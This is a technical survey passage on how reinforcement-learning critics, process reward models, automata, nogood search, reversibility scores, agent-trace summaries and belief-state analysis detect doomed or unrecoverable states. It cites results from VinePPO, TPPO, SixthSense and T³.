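*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) checked the critic of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, against values measured from 256 continuations per state. For the largest model, DeepSeekMath 7B, on competition problems, the share of the critic's estimates that fell within 0.05 of the measured value rose only gradually to 65%. The critic often gave high values to states from which almost no continuation succeeded. For most of training, it identified the best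 of five next steps sampled from the same point at close to the chance rate.

The critic's explained variance, a standard diagnostic, had given no sign of a problem. It measures the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic's estimates account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. It was probably this high because most of the variation is between problems. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the prefix values within each problem have a standard deviation of 0.2. A critic that gives every step its problem's average value then explains 80% of the variance in the true values, even though its estimates contain no information about which step went wrong.

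Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average return of nine fresh continuations per step, and 70–90% of these estimates were accurate. Training iterations took up to twice as long for the 7B model and up to five times as long for a 1.1B model, but both models still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time.

### Critics that settle on the average

Later work found that PPO critics come close to predicting the same value for every step of a problem. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained only the critic. They tested it on about 5,000 intermediate states from 1,000 mathematics problems, using 20 continuations from each state as the reference. Their baseline gave every step of a problem the average reward of 40 complete solutions to that problem. The baseline's mean error was 0.164, compared with the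 critic's 0.161 on unseen data and 0.152 on its training data. The critic's estimates also clustered tightly around the baseline.

These figures are for $\lambda = 1$, so slow bootstrapping cannot explain the errors. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95 raised them only slightly, to 0.169 and 0.158. The training signal is a more plausible cause. Every step of a solution receives the same target, 0 or 1, and the critic has to learn from many solutions which steps determined the outcome.

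Chen and colleagues propose two estimators that need no critic. Numca treats the numbers in a solution as milestones and averages the final rewards of all solutions that have reached the same set of numbers. Hista compares the language model's internal activations with those at other points in solutions to the same problem, and averages the final rewards of the nearest matches. On a larger model, they obtained the following mean errors:

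| Estimator | Number-heavy maths | General maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, on its training data | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| Three continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.083 |

Estimating each state's value from just three continuations was more accurate than every other method in the table. Part of each error comes from noise in the reference values, since 20 continuations leave an average error of about 0.09 for a state with a true value of 0.5. That noise disappears for hopeless states, but an average over all states does not show how accurate the estimators are on those.

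Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured value between neighbouring positions in a solution. At five points during the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they took 64 problems with eight solutions each and ran 128 continuations from each of nine positions per solution. For PPO, the directions matched 50.34% of the time at the first check and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one example, the false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the measured chance of success by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

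Their method changes what the critic outputs. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no discount, Bayes' rule gives

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})},$$

where $\operatorname{logit} V = \log\left(V/(1-V)\right)$ is the log-odds of success. Each token shifts the log-odds by an amount that depends on how much more typical it is of successful continuations than of failed ones. The TPPO critic therefore outputs a shift for each token and adds up all the shifts so far. This form suits lasting failures, because one large negative shift keeps every later estimate low unless positive shifts cancel it.

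Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.5% with PPO to 45.9% with TPPO, but TPPO's critic is still weak at detecting fatal steps. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly in 52.7% of cases, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss function. Some of the remaining errors come from noise in the measured changes. The test also leaves out pairs of positions with no measured change, so it cannot show whether a critic keeps its estimate low once a solution has become hopeless.

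### A correct step and a good chance of success

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which makes it an obvious candidate for finding the step that ruined a run. But some of these models estimate whether the reasoning so far is correct, while others estimate the chance of a right answer from there on. The two can disagree:

| | Most continuations succeed | Most continuations fail |
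|---|---|---|
| No error so far | The solution is on track | The steps are correct, but the model cannot finish from here |
| An error so far | The model repairs the error, or the error does not affect the answer | The error carries through to the answer |

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue for scoring correctness. They object that a score based on continuations also reflects later mistakes, which makes the original error hard to locate. In their formulation, the label $y(\tau_{:t})$ is 1 if the first $t$ steps contain an error and 0 otherwise, so that

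$$y(\tau_{:t+1}) \ge y(\tau_{:t}).$$

An erroneous prefix stays erroneous however the solution continues, and a whole solution counts as wrong if any step is wrong. The model can therefore be trained on final answers alone. It estimates an error probability for every prefix, and training compares a weighted average of these probabilities, which gives the higher ones more weight, to whether the final answer was wrong. When training used only the highest probability, the model soon gave meaningful outputs only at the last step, which is too late for a warning.

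On ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, the method scored 40.2 out of 100 with a 7B model, against 38.1 for the next-best method trained without human step labels. With a 3B model it scored 37.6 against 30.9. The score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, so 40.2 means that even the best of these models often misses the first error or gives a false alarm.

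A model can still reach the right answer after an error appears in its reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), a model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution, a second model inserts a mistake, such as 15 for 1.5, and the first model continues. As the title indicates, models can recover. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a similar test and finds that some continuations correct the mistake openly, while others reach the right answer without mentioning it. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted text than those that recovered without mentioning the mistake. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to flag a wrong step and write a replacement.

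Other evidence looks more like a point of no return. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and ran 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points. In the examples shown, the success rate was high at first, then fell sharply and stayed low. But the sample included only failed solutions, so it leaves out runs in which the model made a mistake and recovered.

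The weakest-link rule is therefore a good criterion for a proof, where one false step invalidates the argument, but a poor one for deciding whether a run can still succeed. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis and acknowledge that models sometimes reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Wang and colleagues prove that once the probability of success reaches zero, it stays there. In practice, unless the response is about to hit its length limit, the probability is seldom exactly zero, because a language model gives almost any correction some small probability.

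### A test for a trained critic

The following test works wherever an agent can resume from a saved state. If the reward measures more than success or failure, average discounted returns replace success rates.

1. Freeze the policy and save states at fixed fractions of complete runs. Include failed runs and provoke some failures deliberately, because a good policy visits few doomed states on its own. Include tasks that the agent almost never solves, too. Chen and colleagues kept only problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%, which leaves out the most hopeless cases.
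2. Run many continuations from each state with the same policy, all the way to the real end. If none of $K$ continuations succeeds, the true chance of success is below roughly $3/K$ with 95% confidence. That is 19% for 16 continuations and 2.3% for 128.
3. Compare the critic's error with the error from predicting each task's average success rate at every step. If the critic is no better, it is of no use for locating a failure within a run.
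4. Examine the states with a true value near zero on their own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states are doomed and the critic gives each of them a 60% chance of success, but is exactly right everywhere else. Its mean error is only 0.03, although it misses every doomed state. Use half of the continuations to select these states and the other half to measure their value, since some states will have no successes merely by bad luck.
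5. In each failed run, find the largest drop in the measured success rate. Check whether the critic's estimate drops at the same place and stays low until the end.
6. If the critic fails, look for the cause. Start with its earlier versions: if one of them gave a true dead end a low value, the network has forgotten it. Otherwise, train a new critic on full returns from the same runs. An improvement points to bootstrapping, including any bias from taking the maximum. If there is none, add more doomed states to the training data. If that does not help either, check whether doomed and safe states look identical in the critic's input, in which case further training cannot separate them.

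## Choosing a state summary that tells doomed states from safe ones

A critic cannot separate states that look identical in its input. Suppose the guard robot's sensors give the same reading on patrol and in the corridor. In 95% of its visits to this reading the robot is on patrol, where the value is 10, and in the other 5% it is in the corridor, where the value is -50. A critic that minimises its squared error settles on the average,

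$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-50) = 7.$$

More data only brings the estimate closer to 7. An alarm based on this estimate must go off at every visit or at none, and if it goes off at every visit, 95% of the alarms are false. Minimising the absolute error is worse, because the best estimate is then the median, 10, which doesn't reflect the corridor at all.

Bootstrapping makes the error in the shared estimate affect the earlier decision. With a discount of 0.9, a patrol step is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and the shortcut $2 + 0.9 \times (-50) = -43$. If both lead to the reading with the estimate of 7, the critic values them at 7.3 and 8.3 and ranks the shortcut higher. Training on full returns avoids this mistake because the shortcut's returns include the penalty directly, although the estimate for the reading itself is still 7.

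The critic needs a state summary that distinguishes any two states with different chances of avoiding failure. This summary can be much smaller than the full state. For example, once a Sokoban box is stuck in a corner that isn't a goal, the puzzle can't be solved, wherever the keeper and the other boxes are.

### Memory of broken rules

Some failures consist of breaking a rule, and the evidence can disappear by the next step. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) describes a farming robot that must keep visiting the first and third of three fields without ever entering the second. If it crosses the second field once, it has failed the task for good, but on the far side its position and sensor readings are the same as if it had gone around.

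Linear temporal logic can express such tasks using operators like "eventually" and "always". Software can translate each formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them as events occur. The automaton for the farming task has four states. Three track the robot's progress between the fields. The fourth is a rejecting sink, which the automaton enters when the robot steps into the second field and can never leave. An agent that receives the automaton's state along with its own position can tell the two situations apart.

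The agent also needs a reason to avoid the sink. In the scheme that Bagatella and colleagues build on, it earns 1 each time the automaton passes through an accepting state, which here marks a completed round. The sink then has a value of zero, but so does every other estimate until the agent completes its first round. Bagatella and colleagues therefore calculate a value $V(b)$ for each automaton state $b$ from estimated transition probabilities, and add the reward

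$$\gamma(b')\,V(b') - V(b)$$

for a move from $b$ to $b'$. Since the sink's value is zero, entering it costs the agent $V(b)$ immediately. The first estimates assume that the agent can make any of the automaton's moves in a single step, so this signal is available from the start of training.

In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) give a reward of -1 for reaching a sink. They consider this important in practice because it lets the policy learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. The agent receives the penalty when it breaks the rule, so discounting cannot shrink it.

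The agent has to follow new instructions without retraining, so it cannot memorise one automaton. It receives numerical features of a formula that describes what remains to be done. One feature, trueness, is the share of combinations that make the formula true when each temporal part is replaced with a yes-or-no variable. "Always stay in yellow" has a trueness of 1/2, which would drop to 0 if the agent left the yellow zone. The agent receives this change as an input before it moves. But trueness can miss a contradiction. "Eventually reach red, and never enter red" is impossible, yet its trueness is 1/4, the same as for a feasible task with two parts.

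Abate and colleagues also tested an agent in an environment with two rooms at the end of one-way conveyor belts. The agent must collect a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, and only one room has the right tool. A policy that is given only the current subtask, collecting the parcel, can succeed at most half the time. When they added features for what will matter after the parcel, their agent learned to choose the right room.

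The conveyor belts also show a gap in this kind of summary. An agent in the wrong room can no longer reach the right tool, but it has broken no rule, and picking up a parcel still moves the automaton closer to acceptance. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a task is feasible in the environment is a separate matter.

### Whether reward teaches an agent to keep track

Many agents are not given an automaton and must learn what to remember. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether agents can learn this from reward alone. In each task, a hidden automaton reads one symbol per step. The agent chooses the symbol with probability $p$, usually 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol and the time remaining, but never the automaton's state. At the end it earns 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.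 In the parity task, for example, the total number of 1s has to be even. The symbols determine the state exactly, so an agent with the right memory has all the information it needs.

Because the automaton is known to the experimenter, an exact oracle can calculate the best possible success rate from state $q$ with $r$ steps left:

$$V(q,r) = p\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1).$$

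Here $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and $V(q,0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. In the parity task, the agent can guarantee success if it controls the last symbol and otherwise has a 50% chance, so the optimum is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Allchin reports all scores as shares of the optimum, so random play, which succeeds half the time, scores 0.67.

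A second measurement, the state probe, checks whether the network has learned the state. The probe is a linear classifier that tries to read the automaton's true state from the policy's internal activations. Its recovery is

$$\frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}},$$

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A recovery of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is a perfect reading. An automaton fails the probe if the average recovery over five training runs is below 0.5. As a control, Allchin trained the same type of network directly on the correct states. It learned them almost perfectly, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failures.

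With a weak learning algorithm, A2C, the parity agent scored 0.66, about the same as random play, and the probe found almost nothing. Five times as much training did not help. With the stronger PPO, the result depended on the structure of the automaton. In a permutation automaton, no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. Differences between histories therefore never disappear, and the agent has to keep a running count from the first symbol to the last. Allchin generated 153 new automata at random, with three to seven states each, and trained PPO agents on them:

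| | Failed the probe | Passed, but scored below 0.85 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 other automata | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The pattern does not depend on the details of the probe. A nonlinear probe confirmed 103 of the 106 failures, and the share of permutation automata that failed stayed between 75% and 87% for pass marks between 0.3 and 0.7.

Training on reward can therefore produce an agent that does not track a state that decides the outcome, even when its network could represent that state. The 106 failures of this kind usually came with poor performance. Their median score was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85. But a poor score alone is not enough to tell whether an agent failed to track the state or failed to act on it. In a task where the input had to end in 1000, the agent scored only 0.41 although the probe could read the state well, so that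 agent needs better control. In a barcode-checksum task, the agent also scored poorly, but the probe found almost nothing, so that agent needs a better memory.

Allchin suggests that later random symbols hide the effect of early actions. In the parity task, one random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Until the agent learns to react to later symbols, an early action affects the expected reward only if the agent also controls every later step. With ten steps left and $p = 0.5$, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

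The 86 failures are not direct evidence about dead ends, because a run in a permutation automaton can enter a dead end only by running out of time. In such an automaton, each symbol sends different states to different next states. If no symbol leads out of a set of states, then each symbol sends the states in the set to every state in the set. No state outside the set can lead into it, because it would share a next state with one inside under the same symbol.

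Allchin's explanation suggests that dead ends should be easier to learn, because once a run enters a rejecting sink, no later symbol can undo the fatal action's effect on the final reward. PPO also solved Allchin's hand-written workflows, some of which required the agent to reach an accepting state and stay there. But a lasting effect on the reward does not guarantee learning. In the 20 other automata where learning failed, the state's influence on the outcome mostly persisted, and none of the structural properties that Allchin tried explains these failures. The agents also visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the experiment does not test dead ends that are rare in training.

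Better observations can help. In a task that required counting in fives, Allchin added a symbol that showed the true state one time in ten and was random noise otherwise. This alone raised the score from 0.50 to 0.90. Even an unreliable sensor for the missing information may help more than further training.

### Short signatures of dead ends

If the environment has a logical description, a program can search for the facts that make success impossible. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld observe in *SixthSense* (2010) that millions of dead ends often have the same simple cause. A Mars rover that has flipped upside down cannot complete its mission, wherever it is and whichever way its wheels point. They call a combination of facts a "nogood" if every state containing it is a dead end.

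A nogood can be a single fact. On an open six-by-six Sokoban floor with four boxes, the fact that a box is in a particular non-target corner covers 209,440 arrangements of the keeper and the other boxes. In Drive, a planning problem in which the agent must reach a destination alive, the car can keep going and even arrive after the agent has died. The fact "not alive" identifies all of these dead ends.

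SixthSense finds nogoods by proposing candidates and testing them:

1. It runs a fast planner from several states and works backwards from the goal to collect about 100 conditions that each guarantee a possible path. A state that meets any of these conditions cannot be a dead end.
2. It builds a candidate that contradicts all of these conditions, preferring facts that are common in the dead ends found so far.
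3. It tests the candidate in a simplified version of the problem that overestimates what the agent can reach. If the goal is out of reach even there, the candidate is a true nogood.
4. It removes any facts that the proof does not need.

SixthSense never labels a solvable state as a dead end, but it can miss dead ends. It looks for nogoods, which are sets of facts that make any state containing them a dead end. Checking a candidate nogood exactly would be PSPACE-complete, and no fast general method is known for such problems. In the Drive domain, ten example dead ends were always enough to find the nogood. On large problems, SixthSense reduced planning time by 30–50% and memory use by up to 90%, and it rarely took more than a tenth of the total running time.

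SixthSense's main weakness is handling a single cause of failure that takes many forms. In Exploding Blocks World, a block is stuck if an exploded block lies anywhere above it in the stack. SixthSense would need a separate nogood for each combination of blocks, and each may be too rare to find. In the Spanner problem from the previous section, with 12 nuts and 24 spanners, missing any 13 spanners is fatal. That gives about 2.5 million combinations, whereas a summary that counts the remaining spanners needs one comparison. Kolobov and colleagues suggest extending the method to a richer logic that can express these general patterns. Even then, nogoods would cover only states with no chance of success and would miss those with a very small chance.

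### Reversibility scores

Without a logical description, recorded runs can still reveal which changes the agent never reverses. The precedence of state $s'$ over state $s$ is the share of their joint appearances in which $s'$ comes later:

$$\psi(s', s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{pairs of visits with } s' \text{ after } s\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{pairs of visits to } s \text{ and } s' \text{ in either order}\right]}.$$

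*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) attributes the measure to earlier work by Grinsztajn. A value near 1 suggests that the step from $s$ to $s'$ is one-way, while a value near 0.5 suggests that the agent moves freely between the two states. An action's score is the average of these values over the states it can lead to.

Suppose the guard robot alternates between its patrol route (P) and a charging station (D), and one recording is P, D, P, D, P. There are six pairs of one P and one D. D comes later in three of them, so D's precedence is 0.5. In another recording, P, P, P, C, the robot enters the corridor (C) at the end. C comes later in all three pairs, so C's precedence is 1. Short recordings can give misleading values. If the first recording stopped after P, D, P, D, the charging station's precedence would be 0.75.

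In large state spaces, a trained classifier can replace these counts. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes one that predicts whether a transition is more likely than its reverse. The paper's own method, PAINT, classifies the agent's current state as reversible or irreversible.

Reversibility is only a rough guide to dead ends. Harmless moves are often irreversible, such as finishing a task or pushing a Sokoban box into a corner that is its target. An agent that has already lost a level may still be able to reverse every move, for example by pushing a box back and forth along the wrong wall. The score also depends on the policy that was recorded, so a door looks one-way if the agent never goes back through it.

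Sorstkins and colleagues tested a related score together with the ability to undo a step. Their score $\Phi(s,a)$ estimates how often the agent returns to $s$ within $K$ steps of taking action $a$, so unlike precedence, a value near 1 means the action is reversible. They subtract $\lambda(1-\Phi)$ from the reward. In addition, if the new target for an action's value is far below the current estimate, a rollback puts the agent back in its previous state. They compared the two parts over 100,000 runs in each of two small grid tasks:

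| Method | Cliff Walking: return | Falls per run | Taxi: return | Illegal moves per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | -399.8 | 2.209 | -1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | -427.5 | 2.378 | -1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | -174.9 | 0.004 | -551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | -179.8 | 0.004 | -567.1 | 0.07 |

The reversibility penalty made the results slightly worse in both tasks, and all of the improvement came from the rollback. Even that improvement is largely due to how the returns were counted. In Cliff Walking, runs lasted 181 steps with ordinary Q-learning and 183 with the full method, so the agent did not reach the goal any faster. The reported returns add up exactly if an undone step adds no negative reward. In Taxi, the full method undid 111.5 steps per run, almost the same as the number of illegal moves under ordinary Q-learning, which suggests that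 the agent kept making the same mistakes.

The experiments by Sorstkins and colleagues also contain no dead ends, since falling in Cliff Walking only sends the agent back to the start. Where rollback is possible, it removes the problem just as Sokoban's undo key does. But this version rolls back when the value drops suddenly, and entering the corridor causes no such drop until the critic has learned about the penalty.

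### Summaries of language-model agents' traces

A language-model agent that uses tools leaves a long record of its actions, called a trace, but it may lose track of its situation even with the trace in view. In a preliminary test, Allchin fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to predict the state of hidden counters without writing out any reasoning. Recovery of the counter states fell from 0.48–0.62 after 8 steps to 0.13–0.25 after 24, and models with 14 billion parameters did no better at 24 steps than models with 1.5 billion. An external summary may therefore be useful to the agent as well as to its overseer.

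*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) turns traces into an absorbing Markov chain. It describes each step by features such as the tool used and any error code, groups similar steps into states, and counts the transitions between states. The chain gives the chance of success from each state, as in the robot example at the start.

Two tests check whether the states are adequate. One compares predicted and observed times to success. The other checks whether adding the previous state to the current one improves the prediction, which would mean that the current state leaves out something relevant. This second test is the important one for look-alike states. On 15 artificial collections in which the previous state did matter, it detected all of the problems, while the timing test detected none.

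On seven further artificial collections, the fitted chain predicted the share of unseen runs that had succeeded by each step to within 0.053. These data came from absorbing chains, so the result does not show that agents' traces behave like one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves tests on recorded runs from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

The method can also hide a dead end, because it adds 1 to every count so that no transition has a probability of zero. Suppose a chain has six states, and one of them, "retry", is hopeless. In 50 visits, the agent stayed there 45 times and failed 5 times. After the adjustment, the ways out of "retry" have counts of 6 for failure, 1 for success and 1 for each of the five other states. If those states lead to success half the time, the chain gives "retry" a success rate of

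$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{5}{12} \times 0.5 \approx 29\%.$$

Anyone using such a chain to look for dead ends should therefore check the raw counts too.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler summary, the type of the last action, such as a search or an edit. Across twelve datasets, this gives automata with 7 to 43 states. With this summary, a coding agent that has just run its tests is in the same state whether its changes are sound or it deleted an essential file 20 steps earlier.

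To predict failure, Cho and colleagues add information about the rest of the run, including how often the agent visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how unusual the transitions were. They measure accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so chance level is 0.5. With complete runs, the AUROC was 0.94 on a telecoms customer-service benchmark and 0.80 for SWE-agent, a coding agent. Checking only whether the automaton could reproduce the trace predicted failure no better than chance.

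Predictions made during a run are much weaker. For SWE-agent, the AUROC was 0.66 a quarter of the way through. A simple monitor gave its warnings after 32% of the run on average, and 85.9% of them were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so warning about every run would have been correct almost as often and would have missed no failures. The monitor's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed failures, was 0.904, compared with 0.914 for warning about every run.

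A learned abstraction can group actions by what they reveal about the outcome. For this, Cho and colleagues choose groups $C$ of action types $A$ that minimise

$$I(C;A) - \beta\, I(C;Y),$$

where $Y$ is the outcome of the run and $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the distinctions that matter for the outcome. They show that merging action types loses no information about the outcome only if the merged types have the same distribution of outcomes. The method raised the AUROC by 0.044 on average over eight datasets, and by 0.143 on a safety benchmark.

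### Testing a summary before relying on it

If an agent can resume from saved states, we can test a summary directly by collecting states that share it, running many continuations from each, and comparing the success rates. Suppose the average success rate is 70%, with 20 continuations per state. If all the states are equally promising, chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/20} \approx 0.10$. If a tenth of the states are doomed and continuations from the rest succeed 78% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.25. A spread well above the chance level means that the summary mixes states with different prospects. A state from which every continuation fails may still be a policy-specific trap, so it is worth repeating the continuations with a stronger agent.

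Adding detail to a summary that fails the test leaves fewer examples of each state. Cho and colleagues compared their small automata with those from RPNI, an older learning algorithm that produced between 382 and 59,510 states. When they used the states to predict the agent's next action, RPNI's average error was 3.40 bits, worse than the 2.44 bits from ignoring the state altogether. Their own automata had an error of 0.93 bits. It is therefore better to add one piece of history at a time and keep it only if predictions on new runs improve.

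The summary must also be ready before the agent acts. DeepLTL, an earlier method for temporal-logic tasks, builds the whole automaton and searches its paths in advance. On grid tasks whose automata had about 1,000 states, it produced no action within ten minutes. The method of Abate and colleagues builds only the states the agent reaches, about seven per run, and completed 91% of the same tasks.

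No summary detects every doomed state, and which errors are acceptable depends on how the summary is used. Rejecting sinks and nogoods are suitable for stopping an agent automatically because they give no false alarms if the rule or model is correct, though they miss other dead ends. A reversibility score gives too many false alarms for automatic stopping, but it can select steps for a check that takes more compute, such as running a set of continuations.

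Sometimes even the complete history does not determine whether the agent is safe. The best summary is then a belief state, which assigns a probability to each situation the agent could be in.

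## Detecting traps in an agent's own beliefs

An agent can fail even when success is still possible, because its beliefs about the world have become too inaccurate. In a number-guessing game, for example, the agent has to find a secret number made of three different digits from 1 to 4. After each guess, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. If the first guess, 123, scores one right and two misplaced, only 132, 213 and 321 remain possible. An agent that misreads the score may become convinced that the number contains a 4 and spend its remaining turns guessing numbers that do. Its next guess could still win, so the agent is in a policy-specific trap caused by its own belief, not a dead end in the game.

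If the hidden state $s$ stays the same throughout the run, Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update its probability $b(s)$ in the agent's belief state $b$ after a question $a$ and an answer $o$:

$$b_{t+1}(s) = \frac{O(o \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{s'} O(o \mid s', a)\, b_t(s')},$$

where $O(o \mid s,a)$ is the probability of that answer if $s$ is the truth. A language model does not carry out this calculation. Its belief is implicit in its text and internal activations, and any update can go wrong.

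Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, measure the distance between a belief and the true state $s^*$ with the potential

$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*).$$

The potential is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, 0.69 when it gives the truth a probability of 50%, and 3.0 at 5%. In the guessing game, an exact reasoner with three equally likely numbers left has a potential of 1.10. Only someone who knows the answer can calculate the potential, so it is useful for analysis but not for detecting traps when the answer is unknown.

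### How errors can outgrow the evidence

Each turn changes the potential in two ways. A useful answer lowers it, by an amount that depends on the question. A faulty update raises it again by the update error $c(b)$, the expected difference in potential between the agent's new belief and the one that Bayes' rule would have given. Zou and colleagues assume that beyond some distance from the truth, this error grows at least in proportion to the distance:

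$$c(b) \ge m\,\Psi(b) - c_0, \qquad m > 0.$$

The benefit of an answer, in contrast, has a ceiling. They assume that every answer has at least some minimum probability under every hypothesis, so no single answer can be decisive. Far enough from the truth, the error therefore exceeds the benefit. Suppose an answer can lower the potential by at most 2 and the error is at least $0.5\,\Psi - 1$. The two are equal at a potential of 6, where the agent gives the truth a probability of 0.25%. Beyond that point, the agent no longer makes progress on average:

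$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi_{t+1} \mid b_t] \ge \Psi_t.$$

Zou and colleagues define a belief trap region as an absorbing set of beliefs in which this inequality holds.

Zou and colleagues tested how errors grow on a task in which the agent infers a user's taste in films by asking which of two films the user prefers. Using more than 150,000 updates by Qwen2.5 models, they compared the agent's new estimate with that of a standard statistical rule. They used the squared distance to the true preferences in place of the potential. At large distances, even the lower edge of the errors rose with distance, with slopes of 0.10 and 0.47 for the two models shown. This supports the assumption for one task, but it does not locate the trap, because the threshold depends on constants that they say nobody can measure directly.

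### Blame for good early questions

A trap can also distort training. Actor-critic methods make an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the run went better than the critic expected. The usual estimate adds up the critic's later surprises:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^j \delta_{t+j}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

If the critic's value keeps falling during a long, useless tail, every fall also lowers the advantage of the good questions at the start. For $\gamma\lambda$ close to 1, Zou and colleagues show that the expected advantage of an early action is negative if

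$$\kappa\rho > \frac{\Delta}{L}.$$

$\Delta$ is the number of steps from the action to the trap, and $L$ is the length of the tail. Inside the trap, the agent's belief in the truth drops by at least $\rho$ per step on average, and $\kappa$ converts that drop into a fall in value. For a useful prefix of 5 steps and a tail of 20 steps, the value must fall by more than $5/20 = 0.25$ per step.

The proof assumes that all values lie between 0 and 1, which makes a fall of that size impossible. Over 20 steps, the value can fall by at most 0.05 per step on average. The same problem arises at any other length, because the total fall $\kappa\rho L$ would have to exceed $\Delta$, which is at least 1. The result therefore shows which way a falling tail pushes the estimate, but gives no usable threshold.

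In the PPO experiments, both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ were 1, so the sum reduces to the final reward minus the value estimate at the start. Suppose a few good questions raise the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, but the agent then enters a trap and fails. The questions receive an advantage of $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$, however many steps the agent spends in the trap. Stopping the sum at the entrance to the trap gives $0.6 - 0.3 = +0.3$.

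The negative figure is not an error for this agent, because the full estimate, averaged over many runs, is negative only if the agent succeeds less often after those questions than the critic expected. Stopping the sum early changes training so that it rewards a question for the information it revealed, even if the agent later fails to use it.

### Cutting training runs that have stalled

The remedy of Zou and colleagues, T³, ends a training run when the set of live hypotheses has stopped shrinking. If $d_t$ measures how much the set shrinks at step $t$, T³ cuts the run once $d_t$ has been at or below a threshold $\Delta_{\min}$ for $k$ steps in a row. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on five tasks with PPO and with two related algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, which compare several runs of the same task and need no critic. The table gives the scores without and with T³:

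| Task | When T³ cuts the run | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Identifying hidden logic circuits | Three turns eliminate no candidate | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Explaining a puzzling story | Five answers in a row are "unknown" | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
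| Estimating film preferences | The estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommending a film | Same rule | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

The scores are percentages of successful runs, except for the story puzzles, where they measure word overlap with the correct explanation. The headline gain of up to 30 points matches the result for number guessing with GRPO. The gain in film recommendation is larger, at 41 points, but ordinary training had made the model worse at that task than the untrained model, which scored 27.7. Both gains came from algorithms that do not use the advantage estimate in the theorem, so the theorem cannot explain them. The token saving of up to 34% comes from the circuit task, where PPO with T³ needed 66.4% of the usual tokens to reach a reward of 0.65.

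Some of the benefit may come simply from shorter runs. On the circuit task, ending runs at random with 10% probability per step raised PPO's score from 61.7 to 69.0, nearly half of T³'s gain. At 50% per step, the score fell to 13.2. On preference estimation, the best random setting reached 44.7, compared with 49.0 for T³.

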